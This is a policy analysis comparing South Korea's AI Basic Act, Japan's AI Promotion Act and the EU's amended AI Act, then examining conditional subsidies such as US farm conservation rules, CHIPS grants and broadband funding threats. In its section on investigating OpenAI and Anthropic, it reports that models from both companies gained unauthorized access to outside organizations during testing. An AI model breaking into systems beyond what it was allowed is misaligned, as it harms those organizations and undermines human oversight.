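South Korean legislators had tried once before to pass a combined AI law. In February 2023, a subcommittee merged seven bills into one that would have promoted the industry and set some duties for trustworthy AI. It also included a principle of allowing new products first and regulating them later, which civil society groups and the national human rights commission opposed. The bill never reached a final vote and expired when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

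The next Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it on December 26, 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting yes. The vote came less than two weeks after the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The law professor Choi describes "overwhelming bipartisan support" in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

Since the 2023 text also combined promotion with risk rules, the combination can't explain why only the second bill passed. Hardly anyone opposed the duties, so the vote doesn't show that subsidies won over opponents. The second bill left out the principle of regulating later. The EU had also adopted its own act by then, which may have made some duties seem normal. The Assembly never voted on the duties alone, so nobody knows whether they would have passed without the promotion measures.

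### What the act offers and requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act has 43 articles. The Vietnamese law journal *Pháp luật và Phát triển* counts 14 on developing AI technology and the industry, and 10 on ethics and trust. The promotional articles cover research, data infrastructure, industrial clusters and help for small companies, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government must also write a national AI plan every three years.

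ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that usually favors light regulation of technology, calls South Korea the first country to put AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single statute. It likes the ambition but considers the duties too blunt. The main ones are:

- Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces.
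- Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, as Connecticut and California do for frontier developers.
- Companies that offer high-impact AI need a risk-management plan, human oversight and records of their safety measures.
- Large foreign companies with no office in the country must appoint a local representative.

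High-impact AI means AI used for sensitive purposes. The list of these purposes in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes assessing schoolchildren. The president can add, by decree, other areas that affect life, safety or basic rights. A large model used for a sensitive purpose can fall under two sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

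The act's promotion measures and risk rules mostly operate separately. A cluster can receive support whether or not its companies manage their risks. The one small link is that public bodies buying high-impact AI must give first consideration to products that have gone through an impact assessment.

### Leniency in the statute and leniency the ministry added

A company risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it fails to give users advance notice, fails to appoint a required representative, or disobeys a ministry order. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

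The ministry can't fine a company simply because its hiring software has no risk-management plan. Officials first have to investigate and order the company to fix the problem, and they can fine it only if it ignores the order. The National Assembly wrote these limits into the statute, along with a year for companies to prepare before the duties began.

The Ministry of Science and ICT then added further leniency by promising at least a year without fines in its November 2025 announcement of the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. An analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium." The analysis also argues that the decree narrowed the act's reach.

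Some critics of the draft wanted the ministry to suspend the duties themselves. The ministry refused in late December but promised to be flexible, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that, by the time the law took effect, the grace period covered investigations as well as fines. Including investigations was a large concession, because an order normally requires an investigation and most of the safety duties carry no fine without an order.

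| Leniency | Source | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A year to prepare | Statute | Ended in January 2026 |
| Maximum fine of 30 million won | Statute | National Assembly |
| No fine for breaking most safety duties until the company disobeys an order | Statute | National Assembly |
| High computing threshold for the largest models | Decree | The government |
| Almost no investigations or fines for at least a year | Ministry policy | The ministry |

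Resuming normal enforcement and raising the fine would each achieve little without the other. If the ministry resumed normal enforcement in January 2027 with the fine unchanged, a large developer could still ignore an order and pay less than it spends on one engineer. Companies would have little reason to worry about even a hundredfold increase in the fine until the ministry started investigating again.

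The grace period is roughly what the two-task model predicts for a ministry that both promotes and regulates AI. But regulators with no promotional role often phase in new rules too, and this ministry refused to suspend the duties. Its decision to give up investigations is a clearer warning sign, because it could have promised not to fine anyone while still finding out who was complying.

### The first ten months in South Korea

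During 2026 the ministry mostly offered guidance and reserved investigations for exceptional circumstances. According to the legal publisher Chambers, it opened a support desk for companies and planned a task force, starting in February, to review the act and its guidelines. The US government's International Trade Administration describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation."

In October, the South Korean news service Newspim still described the law's first year as one of guidance rather than punishment. Its article, Shim (2026), *AWS: South Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference Case for Global Regulation*, reports praise for the law from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS sells AI services, so it has an obvious reason to like a law that is not yet enforced. There is no sign that the ministry has fined anyone.

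Start-ups still found the act burdensome. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a South Korean organization that supports start-ups, 98 percent of AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. Six months after the act took effect, companies were still asking how to tell whether a product counted as high-impact, according to Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026).

Civil society groups, including Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, made nearly the opposite complaint in a joint statement in January, arguing that the act did very little to protect people from AI. The "users" it covers are often the hospitals, banks and public agencies that buy AI, not the patients and loan applicants whose cases they decide. Both complaints can be right, because a start-up has to pay a lawyer to interpret an unclear duty even if no official ever checks, and that expense does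 not help a rejected applicant.

The act's promotional provisions have grown in the meantime. The first amendment reorganized the presidential AI committee, according to MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. Further changes took effect on July 21, 2026. Edaily reports that public bodies must now consider AI products and services first, and that the state will support people who have trouble using AI. Legislators also passed a separate act to encourage AI in public administration. None of these changes seems to have reduced companies' duties.

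Reliable figures on enforcement staff and spending are scarce, but figures on promotion spending are easy to find. South Korea's government planned to spend about 10 trillion won (roughly $6.6 billion) on AI in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Most of this came through the annual budget, and the government could have spent it without the AI Basic Act. The country's AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests models, also opened a month before the act passed.

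The duties therefore have not been weakened, but so far they have had little practical effect. Ten months is too short to call them durable, especially since companies have had little enforcement to object to. Pressure to weaken the act is more likely to come after the grace period, when violations could first cost companies money.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, with support from both the governing coalition and the main opposition party. The act requires a national AI plan and created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which is led by the prime minister and includes the whole cabinet.

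Companies must cooperate with the government's AI measures. If improper use of AI harms people's rights or interests, the government is supposed to study the case and can then give companies guidance and advice. The act sets no fines for ignoring that advice, although privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply.

The headquarters worked fairly quickly, issuing guidelines on the responsible use of AI in December 2025, the same month the cabinet approved the first national plan. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, the Japanese government questioned the social network X and asked for better safeguards, the kind of inquiry the act provides for. X restricted the image tool that month, but many governments were pressing it at once, so not much of the change can be attributed to the Japanese act. South Korean regulators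 were also pressing X, under other laws because the AI Basic Act had not yet taken effect.

One advantage of having no penalties in Japan's law was that officials did not need to offer a grace period and could start asking questions straight away. South Korea has stronger powers but chose to leave them mostly unused in the first year.

Unlike Japan's law, South Korea's requires companies to give notice, label content and manage risk, and it requires large foreign developers to have a local representative whom officials can contact. The ministry could begin enforcing these duties next year without new legislation. In Japan, if a company ignores an official's advice, the government has to find another law that applies or ask parliament for a new one.

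Like New York and Connecticut, Japan didn't need to pass AI risk rules before funding the industry. In November 2024, half a year before its AI act passed, the government announced more than 10 trillion yen in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030.

### The EU reopens its AI Act

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and safety components in medical devices. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Its promotional measures are modest. Each member state must set up a regulatory sandbox, and small companies get priority access to it, simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

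On November 19, 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a set of proposed changes called the Digital Omnibus. Reuters attributed the delays it proposed to a wish to reduce red tape, answer criticism from large technology companies and boost competitiveness (Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *EU*). The Commission also had a practical problem because the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late.

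Reactions to the package were divided. One technology trade group, quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, wanted it to be only "the starting point for deeper reform." Consumer and civil society groups thought the EU was giving up protections for "the uncertain promise of expedited competitiveness."

The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text on May 7, 2026. The Parliament passed it in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

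| Subject | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education | Duties from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Delayed 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale | Delayed 4 months |
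| National sandboxes | Due by August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 | Delayed 12 months |
| AI literacy of staff | Employers work to ensure a sufficient level | Employers support learning, with no guaranteed level | Narrowed |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law, with matching rules due by August 2028 | Moved |
| "Small mid-cap" companies, the size above small and medium | Standard paperwork and fines | Simpler paperwork, lower maximum fines | Narrowed |
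| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 | Added |
| AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Weaker powers over AI systems | Sole regulator of many systems that run on the same company's model, with power to inspect premises | Added |

The Commission originally wanted to tie the start dates for the high-risk rules to when standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for the first group, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explained. The final text uses the maximum delay. Companies get a date they can plan for, but the rules will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

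Legislators also rejected part of the proposed relief. The Commission had proposed moving responsibility for AI literacy from employers to governments, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, but the final version keeps a weaker duty on employers. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* isn't quite right to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back.

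A breach of the high-risk rules can normally bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For mid-caps, the maximum is now whichever is lower, so a mid-cap with €100 million in turnover faces a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

### Why a delay can be permanent

Delaying the start date could have a lasting effect, because the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

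Suppose a company starts selling a hiring program to private employers in March 2027. The program is exempt from the high-risk requirements, and the company can keep selling the same version to new customers after December 2027. Without the delay, the program would have had to meet those requirements from its first day on sale. The 16-month delay therefore exempts new products first sold during that period, for as long as their makers don't change the design. Most AI products change often, which limits the damage, but the rule also gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns.

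### Would more promotion have protected the EU's rules?

The AI Act's promotional measures did little to protect it from delay. Most of the benefits had not arrived, since the national sandboxes weren't due until August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed those too. Small companies that hoped to use a sandbox had no reason to oppose a delay in the duties it would help them meet.

A larger subsidy might not have helped either. The Commission has proposed ten Omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects as different as farming, chemicals and defense, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). An AI Act with generous grants would have faced the same campaign for simpler rules, and the standards would still have been missing. The EU was also promoting AI outside the act through a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centers, which the Commission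 announced in February 2025.

The Omnibus itself combined regulatory relief with new risk rules, including a ban on "nudification" apps. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban gave members who disliked the delays a reason to support the package, and it may help explain why so many abstained instead of voting no.

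The deadline also made this package unlike a free-standing American AI bill, because the rules were due to change even if the package failed. The high-risk rules would then have begun in August without the standards, which few governments wanted. This put pressure on every veto player to agree, and the EU finished in eight months.

The EU's choices about what to cut and what to keep resemble those of the American states. EU legislators postponed the duties that affected many ordinary businesses before those duties had started, much as Colorado's legislators did, but did not change the main duties on developers of the most powerful models.

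### Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to fine their developers until August 2, 2026. The EU thus had a grace period too, but legislators fixed its end date in the statute, whereas South Korea's ministry announced a minimum of one year and can extend it.

Enforcement began soon after that date. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that requests to developers covered security, outside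 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3 percent of annual sales. A company with $500 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to $15 million, about 750 times the South Korean maximum.

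The companies have a serious legal defense, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could reply that a developer must assess the risks of its own tests, at least once it sells the model in Europe. If a court sided with the companies, some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development would fall outside the EU's main AI law.

Like South Korea's ministry, the AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it. It supports AI research and adoption, and the Omnibus lets it run its own sandbox. So a dual mandate doesn't by itself stop a regulator from using its powers. The break-ins probably mattered a great deal, because they turned a safety failure into front-page news and the office would have had to explain doing nothing.

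Staffing could still limit what the AI Office does. The Omnibus requires that the office receive adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure," so its funding still depends on the budget. The Omnibus also allows the office to recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems.

### The three laws compared

| | South Korea | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
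| Balance of the law | Large promotional and regulatory halves | Nearly all promotion | Mostly risk rules |
| Passage | 260 of 264 members present | Government and main opposition party | 523 to 46 in the Parliament |
| Changes by early December 2026 | More promotion; no known cut to duties | None known | High-risk duties delayed and some narrowed; new bans |
| Fines | Up to about $20,000 | None | Up to 3% of yearly sales for general-purpose models |
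| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Guidance; no known fines | Inquiry and advice | Information requests; formal investigations in preparation |

All three laws passed comfortably. The EU's had the least promotion and by far the strictest duties, so promotion doesn't seem to have been necessary for passage. But this comparison covers only three laws, and a South Korean party, a Japanese coalition and a European political group face different pressures.

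Of the two laws with real duties, South Korea's looks more successful under amendment, since legislators have added to its promotional half without cutting the duties. The duties probably survived more because they put little burden on companies than because promotion protected them. Fines were low, and the ministry had agreed not to investigate. Under the EU's high-risk rules, companies faced large fines from a fixed date, so they had far more reason to lobby for a delay.

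Comparisons of enforcement need to account for the laws' different start dates. In June 2026, ten months after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, the Commission had fined no developer and did not yet have the power to. South Korea had a similar record in late November, ten months after its own law took effect. Enforcement in the two jurisdictions could still turn out similar if the South Korean ministry starts investigating in 2027. But even then, the maximum fine it could impose would be negligible for a frontier developer, and raising it would require a new vote in the National Assembly.

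## Making subsidies depend on compliance

A fine of about $20,000 won't deter a frontier developer, but a government that funds a company or buys its products can threaten to stop. Conditional subsidies use that threat to enforce a duty, so they most directly address the risk that a combined law's benefits will outlast its duties. A later legislature can still repeal the duty, but until it does, a company that doesn't comply risks losing government funding or sales.

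### From eligibility to repayment

In the hiring software example, suppose a state offers each vendor a discount on public computing worth $100,000 a year. To be eligible, the vendor agrees to have its software audited every year, which costs $60,000. An official checks the audit and, if it is missing or plainly inadequate, issues a finding that the vendor can contest. If the finding stands, the state suspends the discount and may demand repayment of past discounts.

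The incentive to comply depends largely on when the state checks for an audit. If vendors must show one before they can log in, a vendor gains $40,000 a year by complying, and the state needs few inspectors. If the state takes vendors at their word and inspects one in ten each year, a vendor that skips the audit saves $60,000 and loses $10,000 on average. Cheating would be unprofitable only if a vendor stood to lose more than $600,000, or six years of discounts, if caught. If officials waived half of the penalties, that threshold would rise to $1.2 million.

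Checking compliance before granting the discount doesn't help if the discount is worth less than the audit costs, because the vendor will do without both. A company with its own data centers won't apply. The officials who run the cluster may also excuse missing audits because they want it to look busy. And the legislature can drop the condition but keep the discount, which every vendor in the program would welcome. American farm policy has run into most of these problems.

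### Forty years of conservation rules for farmers

Since 1985, farmers who receive federal farm benefits have had to limit erosion on highly erodible land and avoid draining wetlands to plant crops. The erosion rules cover about 104 million acres, or 28 percent of US cropland, according to GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003). Congress and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) have changed the arrangement several times:

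| When | Change |
|---|---|
| Before the first plans | USDA drops a strict limit on erosion and lets plans take costs into account |
| 1990 | Congress lets USDA reduce benefits, instead of ending them, for farmers who broke the rules in good faith |
| 1996 | Congress removes crop insurance from the benefits at risk, lets farmers certify their own compliance and makes good-faith relief easier to get |
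| 2014 | Congress puts crop insurance subsidies back at risk, with separate treatment of violations |

USDA concluded that the original limit might make farming unprofitable on much of the land, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Have Conservation Compliance Incentives Reduced Soil Erosion*. So officials weakened the requirement before most farmers had to comply, much as Colorado's legislators did with their AI law.

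The 1996 change meant that farmers no longer risked losing crop insurance subsidies if they failed to comply. Those subsidies later became central to farm policy. By 2014, Congress was relying more on insurance and ending the direct payments that had given the compliance condition much of its force. Claassen and Bowman's *Conservation Compliance in the Crop Insurance Era* (2017) found that restoring the link to insurance kept the total amount farmers could lose by not complying close to its level under the 2008 farm law. Without that link, many farms would have had much less to lose.

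In 2013, several farm groups accepted the link again in exchange for conservation groups' promise to oppose new limits on insurance subsidies for wealthy farmers. This was another logroll, but it tied the duty to the benefit. Unlike the colleges in the invented AI bill, the farm groups still needed their partners' help to protect their benefit.

### Did the soil improve?

According to the USDA Economic Research Service, erosion fell by 39 percent (6.6 tons per acre) between 1982 and 1997 on land that was vulnerable to water erosion and subject to the rules. It fell by 24 percent (3.9 tons per acre) on similarly vulnerable land outside the rules. If erosion on the land subject to the rules would have fallen by 3.9 tons per acre anyway, the rules account for the other 2.7 tons, or about two fifths of the reduction.

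Some effect seems likely, but that estimate could be too high or too low. The two groups of fields may have differed in other ways, and for their own economic reasons, farmers were adopting equipment that disturbed the soil less. But farmers who learned a new method on covered fields may also have used it elsewhere, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

Erosion on highly erodible cultivated cropland then hardly changed between 1997 and 2012, which includes most of the period when insurance subsidies did not depend on compliance. Farmers may have already made the easy improvements, but more than 80 percent of the field offices that GAO surveyed thought further reductions were feasible.

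### Inspectors who were also advisers

Two USDA agencies share enforcement. The Natural Resources Conservation Service inspects farms and gives farmers technical help. The Farm Service Agency withholds the money and hears appeals from farmers who think the inspectors were wrong.

GAO found that 48 percent of the conservation agency's field offices skipped at least one required step. More than a third did not check for wetland violations during inspections, and 19 percent did not always cite farmers who failed to carry out an important practice. One Colorado office reported full compliance for four years, though it probably did no inspections during that time.

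Staff attributed part of this to their other job, visiting farmers to give technical help. They feared that farmers would stop asking for advice if it could lead to a recorded violation. They made about 2.1 million such visits in 2000 and 2001 and recorded a problem on only 22. The conservation agency was supporting and restraining the same people, the combination Carrigan found most damaging.

Appeals weakened enforcement further. From 1993 to 2001, the Farm Service Agency waived 4,948 of 8,118 violations, or 61 percent, and gave back $40.4 million of the $59.6 million at stake. Local committees made these decisions, and most of their members were farmers elected by other farmers in the county. The waived penalties averaged about $8,200, compared with about $6,100 for those that stood, so the committees were somewhat more lenient when more money was at stake.

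These figures imply a very weak threat. Inspectors reviewed about 17,500 of 4.5 million tracts of land a year, or one in 257, and the average penalty before appeal was about $7,300. A farmer who broke the rules on one tract could therefore expect to lose less than $30 a year, or less than $10 after waivers.

Yet the rules seem to have reduced erosion. Farmers may have overestimated the risk of losing their payments, and many people obey rules without calculating that risk. Complying was also fairly cheap. USDA designed the plans to be economically viable, and the most common practice, used on 81 percent of highly erodible cropland, was crop rotation. A condition like this can get people to do something that costs them little, but it would be much less likely to get a company to delay a valuable product.

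USDA responded to the criticism by introducing an online system for tracking inspections in 2003 and revising its inspection manual the next year, as GAO later recorded. In July 2015, USDA reported that 98.2 percent of farmers had certified their compliance under the restored insurance link, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). But certification only means that a farmer filed a form. The conservation agency had also claimed 98 percent compliance before 2003, partly because about a fifth of the tracts it selected for inspection were places like permanent rangeland, where violations were unlikely.

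The link has therefore survived for four decades, but for at least some of that time the duty had almost no practical effect. Its survival may even have depended on this, since farmers had little reason to attack a condition that rarely cost them anything.

### Conditions on chip factories

The CHIPS Act's factory grants had stricter written terms and far fewer recipients. A company that accepted a grant could not substantially expand advanced chip production in China or a few other countries for ten years. If it did, the government could reclaim the whole award. Congress wrote that restriction into the statute, along with a requirement that applicants commit to investing in workers.

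The Commerce Department added conditions when it invited applications in 2023. Companies seeking more than $150 million needed a plan to give their workers access to childcare. They also had to share profits with the government, up to 75 percent of the grant, if a project did much better than forecast.

After President Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department began renegotiating awards. Intel's revised agreement of August 2025, which gave the government roughly a tenth of the company, is the best-known case:

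| Condition | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on expansion in China | Statute | Intel's revised agreement still restricts expansion in certain countries |
| Profit sharing | Commerce Department | Dropped for Intel |
| Project milestones before payment | Award agreement | Mostly dropped for Intel, which received $5.7 billion early |
| Childcare plans | Commerce Department | Administration officials objected to them; no clear public record of what each company still has to do |
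| Investment in workers | Statute, with details in each award | No clear public record |

Intel also said that the government would give up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid. In return, the government gained shares that could be worth far more than its profit-sharing rights. So the new terms weren't necessarily worse for taxpayers, but they weakened the government's control over how Intel carried out its projects. The government can't threaten to suspend payments it has already made. And because it is a large shareholder, any penalty it imposed on Intel would also reduce the value of its own shares.

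The conditions that Congress wrote seem to have lasted better than those the Commerce Department added. The evidence is weak because it comes from one company, and because limits on China had strong support in both parties while the childcare requirement did not. But a department can drop its own conditions without asking Congress, so a legislature that wants a safety condition to outlast the current administration should put it in the statute.

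### Using broadband money against state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, used a conditional subsidy to discourage risk rules by restricting how states with "onerous" AI laws can spend federal broadband money. The administration had told states to choose cheaper projects, which left about $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion unused. Under the order, states with onerous laws can spend that remainder only on building networks, as far as federal law allows this restriction.

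The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the money, was supposed to publish the terms by March 2026. It missed the deadline, and in June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, the agency announced another round of network building but left other uses of the money to later guidance, which still has to identify the ineligible states (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

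The threat to broadband funding still had an effect in Missouri. Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, proposed a bill that would always hold a person or organization liable for harm caused by an AI system. It stalled in the state Senate that spring because rural members feared losing about $900 million in broadband money, according to Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", but also said the broadband money was the main source of opposition.

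The rural senators' caution made sense even if they doubted the order was legal. Even a 10 percent chance of losing $900 million is an expected loss of $90 million, and the bill offered their districts nothing as visible as an internet connection. Some senators may also have used the money as a respectable reason to oppose a bill they disliked, since two of those who raised the funding risk also doubted that the state should or could regulate AI.

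Federal pressure seems to have worked elsewhere too, though not always through money. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* lists frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah that stalled or changed. The Utah bill died after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator. Utah's Senate may well consider the idea again as a result.

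The threat did not deter other states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and by mid-June the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from a state or sued one over an AI law, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois passed its audit law almost unanimously. The threat, like sweeteners that win votes, seems to matter most for bills that already have weak support.

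The executive order's BEAD strategy also has a doubtful legal basis. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) argues that Congress divided the money by a fixed formula in a law that never mentions AI, and that the agency can't override the formula just because it dislikes a state's policies. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with an interest in the outcome, but this reading of the statute seems sound. States could still struggle to get a court to decide the question, because the statute mostly limits judges to reviewing the agency's decisions for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

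Delay therefore helps the administration in one respect. Until the agency names an ineligible state, legislators have to guess which laws count as onerous, and opponents have no refusal to challenge in court. But the threat will weaken if states stop believing the money will arrive. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, has proposed returning all of it to the Treasury.

### Which AI companies would care

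Conditions on public computing would matter mainly to universities and small companies. New York's Empire AI consortium started with about $400 million in public and private money for university research. A developer just large enough for the FRONTIER Act's strictest audit spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so $400 million would cover about six weeks of its spending. The largest companies would be even harder to influence this way. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together made well over $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centers.

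For a start-up that sells hiring software, though, a $100,000 discount could easily be the reason it buys an audit. Making computing discounts conditional on compliance therefore suits rules on hiring, lending or health software much better than rules on catastrophic risk. The discounts would reach some of the smaller businesses whose objections helped defeat Colorado's law, and would cover part of their compliance costs.

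Government contracts give more leverage over frontier developers. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is only 6 percent of a year's spending for the developer above, but a company deciding whether to comply will compare the contract with the cost of complying. If a yearly safety audit cost $5 million, a company would have a strong reason to get one to keep a $200 million contract. That amount is also 200 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

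The same contract would give a developer little reason to hold back a dangerous model that it expected to earn $1 billion in its first three months. So procurement conditions could probably get companies to accept audits, report incidents and give government testers access, but probably wouldn't do much to limit what they release. Companies sometimes give up large contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even though the Defense Department threatened to end its contract.

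That dispute also shows that a government can use contracts to remove a developer's safeguards as well as to require them. Even an agency that wants a safety condition may be reluctant to enforce it once its staff rely on the product. Its threat to enforce the condition would be more believable if it had a second supplier ready.

Regulatory sandboxes need no grant money and are easier to suspend, because the state can restore the ordinary rules. The benefit can be large for companies in licensed fields. Doctronic presumably needs its agreement with Utah to renew prescriptions there, so it has a strong reason to accept inspections and report errors. A frontier developer selling a general chatbot usually needs no such permission. An office with few participants may also hesitate to expel one, for much the same reason that the farm advisers recorded only 22 problems in 2.1 million visits.
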